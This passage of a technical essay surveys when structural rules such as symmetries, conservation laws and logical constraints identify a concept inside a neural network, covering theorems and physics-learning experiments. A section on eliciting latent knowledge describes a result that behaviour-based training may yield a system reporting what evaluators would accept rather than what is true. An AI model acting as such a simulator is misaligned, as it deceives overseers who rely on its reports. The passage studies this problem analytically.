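where q is the share of L. It slides smoothly from one end to the other as q changes, which gives the axiom about mixtures of L and N. Mixing in the same third lottery multiplies the difference between two lotteries by a positive number, which leaves their order unchanged. If the outcomes are trips to Rome, Paris and London, X could be the number of letters in the city's name. A ranking by expected number of letters treats a sure trip to Paris as exactly as good as an even chance of Rome or London, and it satisfies every axiom.

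Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that there are no other solutions. Any preferences that satisfy the axioms rank lotteries by the expected value of some utility, and these preferences determine the utility up to its zero point and a positive scale. With n outcomes, the axioms therefore leave n − 2 numbers open, and agents' preferences differ only in these numbers. The averaging rule for games has the same weakness, because the expected value of any final payoff satisfies it.

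As a remedy, Hänni suggests prompting or fine-tuning the model so that its preferences become more salient than other quantities. That may change which solution the search returns, but it doesn't change the set of solutions. Recording the model's actual choices would narrow the set, because each choice between two lotteries excludes the utilities that rank them the other way. However, these choices are labels. Skalse and colleagues show that even preferences over all lotteries between courses of action determine the underlying reward only up to scale, its values on transitions that never occur, and shaping by a potential that is equal at all the starting states.

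Equivariance leaves a similar gap, since two features that rotate with an image can differ by any quantity the rotation does not affect. The table lists what each of the other rules leaves open if it holds exactly.

| Rule | What remains open | Typical impostor | What removes the impostor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player swap | Any difference between the two sides | Which side the ball is on | The averaging rule, or labelled outcomes |
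| Bellman consistency, known rewards, discount below 1 | Nothing, if the data cover every state | A function whose errors cancel on incomplete data | Complete games played with the policy in question |
| Bellman consistency, unknown rewards | Everything | Any feature at all | The rewards, or a strong assumption about them |
| Value equals expected next value | The worth of each final state | The probability of a draw | The player swap, or labelled final states |
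| Player swap and averaging together | The worth of each final state, with opposite signs for the two sides | The expected difference in pawns at the end | Labelled final states |
| Conservation | Any function of the conserved quantities | The energy of one spring instead of the total | A few runs with known total energy |
| Conservation | Anything that identifies the trajectory | The colour of the wall | Filming every run against the same wall |
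| Preference axioms | The utility of each outcome | The expected number of letters in a city's name | The model's recorded choices |

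## General theorems on when structure identifies a concept

The ambiguities in the table above have a common cause. If a transformation turns every solution of a rule into another solution, the rule cannot separate a concept from its transformed version, so it identifies the concept at best up to such transformations. For example, multiplying a solution of the player-swap rule by −1 gives another solution, as does adding a potential to a value function when the rewards are unknown.

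This ambiguity principle is nearly a tautology, but it is useful because one can often list the transformations without looking at any network. The list is usually longer than in the random walk from 0 to 4, where only multiplication by a constant is consistent with both rules, so a single label was enough.

### Counting linear features with Schur's lemma

When the constraint is a symmetry and the candidates are linear, algebra gives the exact number of solutions. A group is a set of transformations that can be combined and undone. For example, the rotations of a picture by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group. A representation assigns a matrix to each transformation so that combining transformations corresponds to multiplying their matrices. If each rotation multiplies a layer's activations by its own fixed matrix, whatever the picture, the layer carries a representation of the group.

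Imagine a layer with four units that record the brightness at the top, right, bottom and left of a picture, written t, r, b and l. A clockwise quarter turn replaces (t, r, b, l) with (l, t, r, b). Three combinations of these numbers behave simply:

- t + r + b + l stays the same.
- t − r + b − l changes sign.
- The pair (t − b, r − l) turns by 90°, like an arrow drawn on the picture that points towards the light.

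No change of coordinates splits the arrow into smaller pieces that the turns keep separate, so mathematicians call all three pieces irreducible. Every representation of a finite group is a sum of irreducible pieces. Schur's lemma implies that a linear map that respects the group sends each irreducible piece either to zero or to an exact copy of itself. A linear feature that must turn with the picture can therefore use only the arrow. Such a feature is the arrow (t − b, r − l) multiplied by any scale and turned by any fixed angle, so it has two free numbers, while an unrestricted linear map from four units to an arrow has eight.

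Because of the fixed angle, a search for "which way is down" could equally return "which way is left". Requiring the arrow to flip when the picture is mirrored rules out "left". Swapping left and right doesn't change which way is down, so an arrow 90° clockwise from "down" still points left, when it should now point right. Only the scale remains free, and because it can be negative, the search could still return "up" instead of "down".

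A more serious ambiguity comes from having many arrows. A layer with 512 units might contain 128 such groups of four, each recording a different kind of brightness, edge or texture. Each group contributes two free numbers, so 256 of the original 1,024 remain. The 128 arrows might include the direction of the light and the direction in which a person is leaning as well as the direction of gravity, and the symmetry does not distinguish between them. In this example the rule divides the number of unknowns by four, the size of the group, however many pictures the researcher turns. Each picture with a labelled arrow, by contrast, supplies two equations, so 128 suitably varied ones would determine the remaining 256 numbers.

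Swapping the players is the simplest case, because the group contains only the swap and doing nothing. Its irreducible pieces are numbers that stay the same and numbers that change sign. Suppose a matrix S turns the activations for any position into those for the swapped position. The activation space then splits, as a single feature does, into a part that the swap leaves alone and an odd part that it reverses. Every linear function of the odd part satisfies the rule, and the dimension of the odd part is

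½(n − trace of S)

where n is the number of units and the trace is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. With 512 units and a trace of 288, it is 112.

These counts assume that the transformation acts on the activations through a fixed matrix, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. Without such a matrix, fewer linear features satisfy the rule exactly, perhaps none, and the search returns the closest approximation. How closely trained networks follow such symmetries has to be measured experimentally.

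### Independence is not enough

Machine learning researchers once hoped to find the natural concepts in a set of images with an even weaker rule, which was to train a network so that its features were statistically independent. They supposed that a few separate factors produce each image, such as an object's size, colour and position, and that a network trained this way might recover them. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this approach, called disentanglement, cannot work without further assumptions.

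Their argument is easiest to follow with two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, that both follow the standard bell curve. The mixtures

(z₁ + z₂)/√2  and  (z₁ − z₂)/√2

are also independent and also follow the standard bell curve. A world built from the mixtures would produce exactly the same images, equally often, as a world built from the original factors. No amount of data separates the two worlds, although each mixture depends on both factors. For factors with other distributions, Locatello and colleagues stretch each one into a bell curve, rotate, and undo the stretching. This gives infinitely many alternatives in which every new factor depends on every old one.

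The theorem requires at least two continuous, mutually independent factors and a method that receives only separate observations. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent factors. They also stress that the theorem concerns arbitrary worlds, so a method could still succeed if its built-in biases happened to match the structure of the real world.

To test whether existing methods had such luck, they trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well a model separated the true factors. Adding the strength of the independence penalty raised this to 59%, and the rest came from the random numbers used to start training. They also could not find a way to pick out the good models without labels. Settings that had done best on one set of images, by one measure, beat or matched a randomly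 chosen model only 54.9% of the time on another set and another measure. These results are what one would expect when many solutions fit equally well and chance determines which one is found. A simple check for any search by invariance is therefore to repeat it from different random starts. If the runs return different features with equally low losses, the rule has not identified the concept, although agreement between runs would not prove that it has.

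The theorem doesn't cover searches that use contrast pairs or successive states, because these link one observation to another. If the player swap reverses z₁ and leaves z₂ alone, it doesn't reverse mixtures of the two, so the rule excludes them. If the swap reverses both factors, it also reverses every mixture of them, so the rule can't distinguish the factors from their mixtures.

### Knowing how the state changes

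Knowing the law by which a system changes is much more informative. Suppose a toy train moves exactly 1 metre along a track between photographs, and no two positions look alike. We look for a function that assigns a number to each photograph and whose output rises by 1 at every step. The train's true position z satisfies this. So does

z + 0.1 · sin(2πz)

which stretches some parts of each metre and squeezes others. It passes because the wave repeats every metre, so the train is always at the same point of the wave in successive photographs.

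Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2021), in *Properties from Mechanisms*, proved that all the alternatives arise in this way. In their setting, a known mechanism m moves the hidden state from z to m(z), and every state produces a different observation. An encoder is a function that reads the state off the observation. Let e be the true encoder and ê any other invertible encoder whose outputs also follow the mechanism. Since both are invertible, some transformation a converts one into the other, so that ê(x) = a(e(x)). After one step the true state is m(z). The other encoder's output must then be a(m(z)), because it is the transformed state, and also m(a(z)), because it follows the mechanism. Hence

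a(m(z)) = m(a(z))

This means that a commutes with the mechanism m, so applying a before or after the step gives the same result. Conversely, any invertible a that commutes with m produces an encoder that fits all the data. Known dynamics therefore determine the state up to the symmetries of those dynamics. If nothing ever moves, every invertible transformation commutes with m, and the rule doesn't narrow down the choice of encoder.

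Having several mechanisms rules out more choices of a, because a has to commute with all of them. If the train also has a setting on which it moves √2 metres per step, the wave has to repeat every metre and every √2 metres, and the only continuous function that does both is a constant. The position is then known except for where zero lies. A setting of 2 metres would not have ruled out any more waves, since a wave that repeats every metre also repeats every two. Ahuja and colleagues prove a version of this for states of d numbers that change by a known linear rule plus one of at least d + 1 different known offsets. Under technical conditions that exclude such waves, only the zero point remains unknown.

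Uncertainty about the mechanism allows another kind of false solution. If the researcher knows that the train moves 1 metre per step but not in which direction, then −z fits as well as z. Ahuja and colleagues call this imitation, because a transformation makes one possible mechanism look like another. They also show that the state is still determined up to a linear transformation and a shift if the researcher knows only that the mechanism is linear with changing offsets, but not the values of the coefficients or offsets.

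The state of the spring from the previous section moves around a circle by a fixed angle per step. If that angle is not a rational fraction of a full turn, the continuous transformations that commute with the motion can apply any invertible function to the radius and shift the phase by an amount that depends on the radius. Using the full dynamics instead of only the conservation law therefore leaves the energy as ambiguous as before, but it also requires the encoder to track where the spring is in its cycle, which a conserved quantity leaves out.

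Ahuja and colleagues assume that the encoder is invertible and that the data cover every possible state, and they acknowledge that there is no general method for enforcing invertibility. A search for a single concept deliberately gives up invertibility, because a probe discards most of the information in the activations. This makes degenerate solutions possible again. For example, a probe that outputs (0, 0) for every image of the spring satisfies the dynamics perfectly.

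### Wrong concepts that satisfy a logical rule

Logic also provides constraints. A neuro-symbolic system combines a neural network that detects concepts in an image with a program that reasons about them. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) discusses a driving example in which the program orders the car to stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. Only the correct action is labeled. A network that classifies every pedestrian as a red light still stops whenever it should, so training doesn't correct the mistake. Reusing its concepts in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency could be fatal.

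Marconato and colleagues call such a solution a reasoning shortcut. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes it in a form that matches the ambiguity principle. If β is the program and c the true concepts, a shortcut comes from a relabelling α for which

β(α(c)) = β(c)

Marconato and colleagues therefore count the possible solutions by counting the relabellings that leave the program's output correct on all the training data. The count depends on the program and on how the network is allowed to extract the concepts.

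The label "a XOR b" of two bits, a and b, is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Flipping both bits leaves the label unchanged, so a detector that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 always gets the label right despite misreading both bits. If the label is "a plus b", the same detector fails, because it reads two 0s as two 1s and gives a sum of 2 instead of 0. The table gives the number of solutions, including the correct one, when the data contain every combination of bits.

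| Label | One reader sees all the bits together | A separate detector for each bit | One detector shared by all the bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| a XOR b | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| a XOR b XOR c | 65,536 | 4 | 1 |
| a plus b | 4 | 1 | 1 |

If a single detector reads all the bits together, even knowing their sum doesn't identify them, since the detector can swap (0, 1) and (1, 0). Applying the same detector to each bit separately rules out this swap. With three bits under XOR, it also rules out flipping every bit, because an odd number of flips changes the label. It doesn't rule this out with two bits, because flipping both leaves the label unchanged.

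Marconato and colleagues tested three neuro-symbolic methods on three-bit XOR and on adding two handwritten digits. The training data included every combination of bits or digits, so adding more could not rule out shortcuts. Among runs that fitted the labels almost perfectly, all of those on XOR and between 83% and 100% of those on addition had learned a shortcut. None did when the network was restricted to reading each bit or digit separately and in the same way.

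That restriction is not enough when the data are incomplete. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) gives a minimal example with only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A shared detector that reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 gets both sums right. Marconato and colleagues trained on 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 8 with only even digits and 8 with only odd ones. The three methods had F1 scores of 85 to 99 on the sums and less than 1 on the digits, where F1 is a score out of 100 that penalises both misses and false alarms.

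A second rule can fix this. In another experiment, with only three pairs of digits, training on sums alone gave a digit score of about 0 for all three methods, and training on products alone gave 38 to 78. Training on both gave 98 to 100. Each rule was ambiguous on its own, but each excluded the wrong solutions that the other allowed, much as the swap and averaging rules did in the random walk.

There is no simple test for whether a set of rules is sufficient to identify the concepts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) shows this with detectors that must each stand for a different symbol. Suppose four detectors stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3, the first and last must add up to 3, and so must the middle two. Eight assignments satisfy these rules. Learning that the first detector stands for 0 leaves two assignments, and a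 label for either middle detector then leaves only the correct one.

No rule connects the two pairs, but a solution can be ambiguous even when rules connect everything. If three detectors stand for 0, 1 and 2, and each must be one more than the previous one, counting 0 as the successor of 2, then (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) all pass. Exchanging any two symbols breaks a rule, so a researcher who checked only such exchanges would wrongly conclude that the solution was unique. Takemura and colleagues also point out that a solution may not be unique even if no relabelling works for all solutions, because a relabelling that fails for some solutions may still convert one solution into another. Finding a symmetry with the ambiguity principle therefore shows that impostors exist, but finding no symmetry does not rule them out.

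Checking for uniqueness is coNP-complete in general. A second solution is easy to verify once found, but no known method can quickly rule one out in every case. For small problems, a program can enumerate the solutions.

The problem also affects realistic tasks. On real driving scenes described by 21 concepts, one method that Marconato and colleagues tested scored 71 on actions and 39 on concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to about 61 and lowered the action score to 68. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) instead adds a preference for combinations of concepts that fit known relations between them. This constraint can help only against relabellings that break those relations.

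Training these systems can create any shortcut that the data permit, whereas a probe of a trained network can find only what the fixed activations already contain. The same solutions satisfy the rule in both cases, but a frozen network may represent very few of them.

### Newman's objection and natural properties

Newman objected to Russell that if we know only the structure of a set of things, we know little more than how many there are. This is the extreme case of the ambiguity principle. For example, a theory might consist only of the claim that some relation orders ten things from worst to best. Any ten spoons satisfy this theory, because we can assign them to places in the order however we like and define the relation as the resulting set of pairs. Any reshuffling of the spoons gives another solution.

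The standard reply is that not every set of pairs should count as a relation. David Lewis argued that some properties are more natural than others. For example, "being an electron" is more natural than "being an electron or a spoon". On his view, a term refers to the most natural candidate that fits what people say with it. This rules out the arbitrary matchings, but the standard of naturalness has to come from outside the structure.

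For neural networks, Hänni considers only useful learned features, a restriction that very effectively excludes features that fit the structure by chance. If a feature took random signs on the positions in 1,000 mirror-image pairs, the probability that it had opposite signs on every pair would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Even among a billion such features, almost certainly none would meet this condition.

The unintended features that remain satisfy the rule for a reason. One example is the ball's side in Pong, a natural feature that a network needs to play well. Restricting the search to natural features therefore answers Newman's objection in its general form, but it does not show that the one natural feature that passes is the intended one.

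In practice, most searches cover all linear functions of a layer, not just its learned features. If the layer represents both the value and the ball's side, every weighted sum of the two is a candidate again, including sums the network doesn't use.

### When good descriptions must agree

Eisenstat (2025), in *Condensation*, proves a more optimistic theorem about when two different ways of dividing data into concepts must produce the same concepts. The data consist of several observed variables. Each concept has a scope, which is the set of variables it is about, and the concepts whose scope includes a variable must be enough to reconstruct that variable. To answer a question about some of the variables, one reads every concept whose scope includes any of them. A description is good if this requires reading few bits.

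Suppose a coin decides whether two cards are both red or both black, and each card is then independently high or low. Each card carries 2 bits of information, but the pair carries only 3, because the colour is shared. If the two cards are stored separately, answering a question about both takes 4 bits. If the colour is stored once, with both cards as its scope, and each card's height is stored separately, a question about both cards takes 3 bits and a question about either one takes 2, which is the minimum in each case.

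Eisenstat proves that if two descriptions reach this ideal, then for any set of variables, the concepts covering at least that set carry the same information in both. An approximate version holds for descriptions that come close. If a person's concepts and a network's both described the world this efficiently, the person would have good reason to expect to find their concepts inside the network. Unlike Newman's reshuffled relations, these concepts must account for the data in detail and do so efficiently.

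However, the theorem's conditions are demanding, and some data have no ideal description. For example, two coins that agree nine times out of ten share information, but they have no common fact that one could read off either coin with certainty and store once. If we store the coins separately, we use 2 bits to answer a question about the pair, which contains only 1.47 bits of information. If we store the pair as a single concept, we use 1.47 bits to answer a question about one coin, which contains only 1 bit. The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find a good description, and whether trained networks come close to one has to be tested empirically.

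Even when the theorem applies, it guarantees only that the descriptions agree on information. One might store a quantity and the other its negative, or one an energy and the other its square root. The theorem also doesn't separate two concepts with the same scope. If the cards also shared a suit that was independent of their colour, the theorem would guarantee that both descriptions held the colour and the suit together, but one might store them as two unfamiliar mixtures. In Pong, the value and the ball's side both depend on much of what is on the screen, so this kind of agreement could show that a network contains the value somewhere without showing which feature it is.

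### Eliciting latent knowledge

The ambiguity principle also applies to training an AI system to be honest. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a system to report what it believes, including about facts its developers cannot check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines honesty as giving the most probable answer according to the system's own model of the world. It compares an honest system with an evaluation simulator, which gives the answer the evaluator would consider correct.

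Their example is a system that judges whether computer code works. Engineers correctly label snippets that they can assess. On these snippets, "this code works" and "an engineer would say this code works" always have the same answer, so a system that reports the first and a system that reports the second both fit the labels perfectly. The two systems differ only on code with a fault too subtle for an engineer to notice. Replacing one system with the other is a transformation that leaves the training constraint satisfied.

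Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that does not favor any one of several equally capable systems may produce the simulator. This rules out a guarantee of honesty but does not predict dishonesty. Under a stronger companion theorem, if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict, then every system capable enough to score as highly as possible in all circumstances is a simulator. Both results assume that the developers and the system describe the world with the same variables, so they do not cover the case where the system has no counterpart of a human concept.

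The impossibility theorem covers only training that depends on behaviour alone, so it does not apply to methods that select between systems by examining their activations. Friedl and colleagues name feedback based on interpretability as a subject for future work. A search by invariance is one such method, since two systems that give the same answers may have different activations. It can still return the wrong feature, however. Engineers who think a piece of code works also deny that it fails, so a feature that represents their opinion satisfies the negation rule, as does one that represents the truth. To separate the two, a researcher would need a rule that the truth satisfies and the engineers' opinion violates.

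## Recovery tests: conserved quantities in simulated physics

The theory shows which features satisfy a rule, but when several do, it doesn't predict which of them a search will return. Simulated physics is well suited to testing this because the experimenters choose the laws of motion. They can therefore calculate the true energy at every moment and compare it with what the search returns.

Most of these studies train a new network on a system's recorded positions and momenta, rather than examining the activations of an already trained one. The new network learns to turn each recorded state into a number that stays constant over time. A probe on activations could use the same loss, so the experiments show how well the loss works and which of its solutions training favours. However, they leave out much of what makes activations difficult to search. Positions and momenta include no irrelevant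 features such as wall colour, and they usually contain everything needed to calculate the energy, whereas a layer's activations may lack some of it.

### Avoiding the constant solution

The shared objective is an output that varies little along each trajectory but differs between trajectories, which rules out constants. Ha and Jeong (2021), in *Discovering conservation laws from trajectories via machine learning*, trained a network only to reduce variation along trajectories, and its output did become nearly constant everywhere. Their method, ConservNet, prevented this by adding random noise to the states. Its loss for one trajectory was

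Var F(x) + |Q − Var F(x + noise)|

where F is the network's output and Q is a positive number chosen in advance. A constant output has zero variance with or without noise, so its loss is Q. Energy does better because noise moves a state off its trajectory and changes its energy. With a suitable scale, energy makes both terms zero.

Because the noise provides the contrast, ConservNet could learn from a single trajectory. Ha and Jeong trained it on 6.5 seconds of a recording of a real double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another), and its output stayed steady for the remaining 1.6 seconds. They could compare the learned function with the energy formula only by eye, because a single trajectory has only one energy value.

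On simulated planetary orbits, which conserve both energy and angular momentum, ConservNet returned the angular momentum. It found the energy only when every orbit in the data had the same angular momentum. Ha and Jeong suggest that ConservNet returned angular momentum rather than energy because of the scale of the data. Angular momentum covered a range about ten times as wide as energy, and the noise term may favour functions that change steeply.

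*ConCerNet* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2023) compared trajectories with one another instead. For each state, it added up the squared differences between the network's output for that state and its outputs for the other states on the same trajectory, then divided by the same sum over all trajectories. The loss was the average of these fractions. With ten trajectories of equal length, a conserved quantity that differs between trajectories has a loss of 0, while an output that varies in the same way on every trajectory has a loss of 0.1. Shrinking the output towards a constant does not lower the loss, because both sums shrink by the same factor.

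The function learned without labels had an R² of 0.997 with the energy of a spring, where R² is the share of the variation that a straight-line fit explains. An experiment on heat in an insulated rod was closer to a search inside a network. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it, first reduced 101 temperatures to 9 numbers. The search used only those 9 numbers, and the function it found had an R² of 0.9995 with the total heat.

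On planetary orbits, the R² was 0.994 with angular momentum and 0.858 with energy. Both figures can be this high only if energy and angular momentum were closely correlated in the data, so the second figure is not evidence that the search partly found the energy. When Zhang and colleagues gave the network two outputs, these tended to be linear functions of each other, so the second added nothing.

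The main aim was to improve predictions by correcting a simulator so that it never changed the learned quantity. This correction cut the mean squared error for the orbits from 0.79 to 0.14. Any one-to-one function of a conserved quantity would work equally well for this purpose.

### False positives

A search that always returns its best candidate will return one even if the system conserves nothing. *From Data to Laws* tests for this false positive on nine simulated systems, four of which it lists as having a conservation law: a weight on a spring, two weights joined by springs, the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey, and the Hénon–Heiles model of a star moving in a galaxy. It lists the other five as having none: a double pendulum, the Lorenz model of convection, a small body moving near the Earth and Moon, and two equations for waves and fluids.

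The method trains ten networks from different random starts, using the ratio of the variance within trajectories to the variance between them as the loss. It keeps the best network and generates formulas that approximate its output, as well as formulas built directly from simple terms. Each formula must then pass two tests on new trajectories. Its standard deviation along a trajectory must average less than 1% of its mean, and its mean must vary between trajectories at least ten times as much as the formula typically varies within one.

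The reported discovery rate was 1 on the four systems with a listed law, the false-discovery rate was 0, and the method accepted nothing on the other five systems. These results also held with added noise. Without the second test, the method accepted a false positive on the Lorenz system. The formula varied by only 0.028% along each trajectory, but it also hardly differed between trajectories, so it was essentially a constant. The second test would not remove a false positive such as the colour of the wall, which can differ between trajectories.

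"Discovery" here means only that a formula passed both tests. For the single spring, the best formula was a trigonometric expression, not the energy. The spring's stiffness and mass varied from run to run, but the search received only position and momentum. Suppose two runs start at position 1 with no momentum and a stiffness of 1. The weight passes the centre with momentum of magnitude 1 if its mass is 1, and 0.71 if its mass is ½. Because both runs start from the same position and momentum, a function that stays constant on each run must have the same value at both of these later states. Repeating the argument for all other masses and stiffnesses shows that the function must have the same value everywhere. The accepted formula can therefore be conserved only approximately.

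The Hénon–Heiles result is more convincing, because only the starting state varied. The method listed all products of the four state variables up to degree four and found the weighted sum that varied least along the trajectories. This requires no gradual training, because the best weights are the eigenvector of the within-trajectory covariance matrix with the smallest eigenvalue. The result was the exact energy formula. It has degree three, so its square has degree six and was not among the candidates. One could do the same calculation with a layer's activations in place of the products. After removing directions that never vary, the number of eigenvalues near zero would show how many independent linear features the layer conserves.

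The list of systems without conservation laws is also doubtful. A double pendulum simulated without friction conserves energy, and Ha and Jeong give the formula. The motion of a small body near the Earth and Moon, in its standard form, conserves a quantity called the Jacobi constant. The method missed a law in each of these two systems. The two wave equations conserve the average height of the wave, but this was zero in every run, so there was nothing useful to find. Only the Lorenz system has no conservation law. The method therefore found laws in at most four of the six systems that had one worth finding, and the evidence that it avoids false positives is weaker than five correct rejections would suggest.

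### Searching for energy with and without labels

In *Prediction Is Not Physics*, Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026) tested whether conservation is enough to single out energy. Their study was a university course project with one random seed per condition, so small differences in its results mean little. They simulated a projectile, a pendulum and a spring, and trained three kinds of model to output a conserved quantity. The first was an unrestricted network. The second was a weighted sum of simple terms, such as squared velocity and the cosine of the angle. The third added a function of velocity to a function of position, which is how kinetic and potential energy combine.

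The loss was the squared change in output from one time step to the next, plus a penalty if the outputs varied too little between trajectories. In most runs, the researchers also used energy labels. They put the output and the true energy on the same scale and compared them at the start of each trajectory. The table shows the R² between each model's output and the true energy.

| Model | Energy labels? | Projectile | Pendulum | Spring |
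|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted network | Yes | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| Unrestricted network | No | 0.711 | 0.0006 | 0.0002 |
| Weighted sum of simple terms, short training | Yes | 0.996 | 0.781 | 0.956 |
| Velocity part plus position part | Yes | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |

Bukowski and colleagues conclude that many quantities satisfy the conservation loss and that the labels select the energy from among them. This makes sense for the projectile, whose horizontal velocity also stays constant. It does not fully explain the pendulum and spring results, because every quantity those systems conserve is a function of their energy, and most increasing functions of energy would have a far higher R² than 0.0002. Zhang and colleagues reached 0.997 on a spring without labels.

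The difference may come from the loss. The time steps were 0.005 seconds apart, and the spring took about 2 seconds to complete an oscillation, so the mean squared change in the weight's position over one step is only about 0.025% of the position's variance. Position therefore comes close to satisfying this loss, even though it does not measure energy. ConCerNet's loss would penalise position heavily, because it compares states from the whole trajectory. Bukowski and colleagues do not report how much the unlabelled outputs varied along whole trajectories. That measurement would show whether the search had found an odd function of energy or something that was not conserved.

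Correlation with energy can also mislead, as the weighted sum of simple terms shows. After short training on the pendulum, the sum consisted mostly of squared angular velocity, which measures kinetic energy. Kinetic energy rises and falls with every swing, but the sum's R² with total energy was 0.78. Longer training on more data raised the R² to 0.9998.

Bukowski and colleagues also trained a diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise, to predict the next state from the current one. Its predicted trajectories were accurate, with mean squared errors between 0.0003 and 0.006. But the energy in them fluctuated 7,500 to 36,000 times as much as in the true trajectories, even though the researchers nudged each step to keep the learned energy constant.

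These ratios make the failure look larger than it was, because the energy in the true trajectories varied only through numerical error. The pendulum's predicted energy fluctuated by about 0.023, while energies in the data could range from about −9.8 to 4.5. The result still matters for searches inside networks, because a network can predict well while breaking the rule that the search relies on.

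### Extracting symmetries from a trained network

In *Interpretable Conservation Law Estimation by Deriving the Symmetries of Dynamics*, Mototake (2020) searched a trained network for symmetries instead of constant outputs. By Noether's theorem, if a continuous transformation, such as a shift or rotation, leaves a system's laws of motion unchanged, the system has a corresponding conserved quantity. Symmetry under shifts in space gives momentum, symmetry under rotations gives angular momentum, and symmetry under shifts in time gives energy.

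Mototake trained an autoencoder on pairs of successive states. Such a network reconstructs inputs well if they resemble its training data and poorly if they do not. The next step was to transform all the data with a candidate matrix and feed them to the network without retraining it. If the reconstruction error stayed low, the matrix turned possible motions into other possible motions. Mototake sampled many matrices, kept those with low error, and fitted equations to them to find the smallest transformations they contained. Noether's theorem then gave the conserved quantity G through

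δq = ε · ∂G/∂p,  δp = −ε · ∂G/∂q

where δq and δp are the small changes in position and momentum, and ε sets their size.

For a particle in a circular orbit, the surviving matrices were close to rotations, and they led to the formula x₁p₂ − x₂p₁, which is the angular momentum. The method also recovered the momentum of a freely moving particle, and found that a simulated school of 200 fish swimming in a ring conserved angular momentum, as an earlier study had suggested.

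This approach can distinguish angular momentum L from its square. Replacing L with L² in the equations multiplies every change by 2L, so states with more angular momentum would rotate further. No single matrix does that to all states, and Mototake considered only single matrices. The answer therefore depends partly on the researcher's choices, which include the coordinates in which to look for a symmetry. Each experiment involved only one law.

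The network in this method is an ordinary autoencoder with no conservation laws built in, so the result reveals something it learned from data. But the test uses only the network's inputs and outputs, so it shows that the network has learned a symmetry but not which direction in its activations, if any, represents the conserved quantity.

### Building conservation into a network

Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, treat networks that learn conserved quantities to improve their own predictions as a separate family of methods. Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, designed a network that takes position q and momentum p and outputs a single number, H. It predicts the motion from the slopes of H:

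dq/dt = ∂H/∂p,  dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

Along this motion, H changes at the rate ∂H/∂q · ∂H/∂p − ∂H/∂p · ∂H/∂q, which is always zero, so the predicted motion conserves H whatever the network has learned. Training only has to adjust H until the predicted motion matches the data.

Matching the data also constrains H much more tightly than conservation does. If H were the square of the energy E, the predicted motion would run at 2E times the true speed. Only an added constant is left undetermined, and the learned H did differ from the energy by a constant. But the design assumes that a conserved quantity exists. For a real pendulum that slowly lost energy to friction, the network predicted motion that roughly conserved energy.

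In *Noether Networks*, Alet, Doblar and colleagues (2021) chose the conserved quantity during training. They generated 41,460 candidate formulas for a pendulum and 72,372 for a spring, then adjusted the constants in each formula to make it vary as little as possible along real trajectories. They kept a formula if it varied about a hundred times less on real trajectories than on random sequences, which left 210 for the pendulum and 219 for the spring. Some of these were probably functions of energy and others only roughly constant, but having so many left shows that a constancy test alone does little to identify a conserved quantity.

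The researchers then used each remaining formula to correct a prediction network, so that its predictions kept the formula's value more nearly constant, and chose the formula that gave the most accurate predictions. This second rule selected the energy from about two hundred candidates without any energy labels. The chosen formulas were p² − 2.99 cos q for the pendulum and q² + 1.002p² for the spring, where the true coefficients are 3 and 1. The method also worked on the real pendulum, where friction meant that no formula of this kind was exactly conserved.

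Both designs make the conserved quantity an explicit part of the model, so there is no need to search the activations for it. They therefore reveal little about ordinary networks, whose structure doesn't require them to represent energy separately. The ordinary networks that Greydanus and colleagues trained for comparison fitted the observed motion about as well on the simple tasks, but the energy of their predictions drifted.

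### Telling energy from a function of energy

Since any function of a conserved quantity is also conserved, researchers need another way to tell whether they have found the energy itself. R² can do this only if the data cover a wide range of energies. If energies are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the R² between energy and its square is 0.94, but if they are spread evenly between 1 and 2, it is 0.993. Ha and Jeong also note that a function of the true quantity looks like a straight line over a small enough range.

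Rank correlation, which Bukowski and colleagues also report for the models trained with labels, cannot distinguish energy from an increasing function of energy, because it equals 1 for both. Counting independent quantities cannot either, because energy and its square count as one. An exact formula can distinguish them, as can a comparison with the speed of the motion.

| Study | How it judged success | Could this tell energy from its square? |
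|---|---|---|
| Ha and Jeong | Correlation with the true quantity and variation along trajectories | Only over a wide range of values |
| Zhang and colleagues | R² with each known conserved quantity | Only over a wide range of values |
| *From Data to Laws* | Variation along and between trajectories | No, although the exact Hénon–Heiles formula does |
| Bukowski and colleagues | R² and rank correlation with energy | R² could over a wide range, but rank correlation could not |
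| Mototake | Match with the known formula | Yes, for the angular momentum it recovered |
| Greydanus and colleagues | Accuracy of the motion and comparison of H with energy | Yes, because the square gives the wrong speed |
| Alet and colleagues | Match with the known formula and accuracy of predictions | Yes, from the formula |

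## Searches inside agents: player swaps and Bellman consistency

Unlike most of the physics experiments, a search inside an agent has to work with activations that training has already shaped. Agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) are good test cases because many of them have a part that estimates future reward, and a researcher can compare that estimate with what the search returns.

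### Swapping the players in Pong

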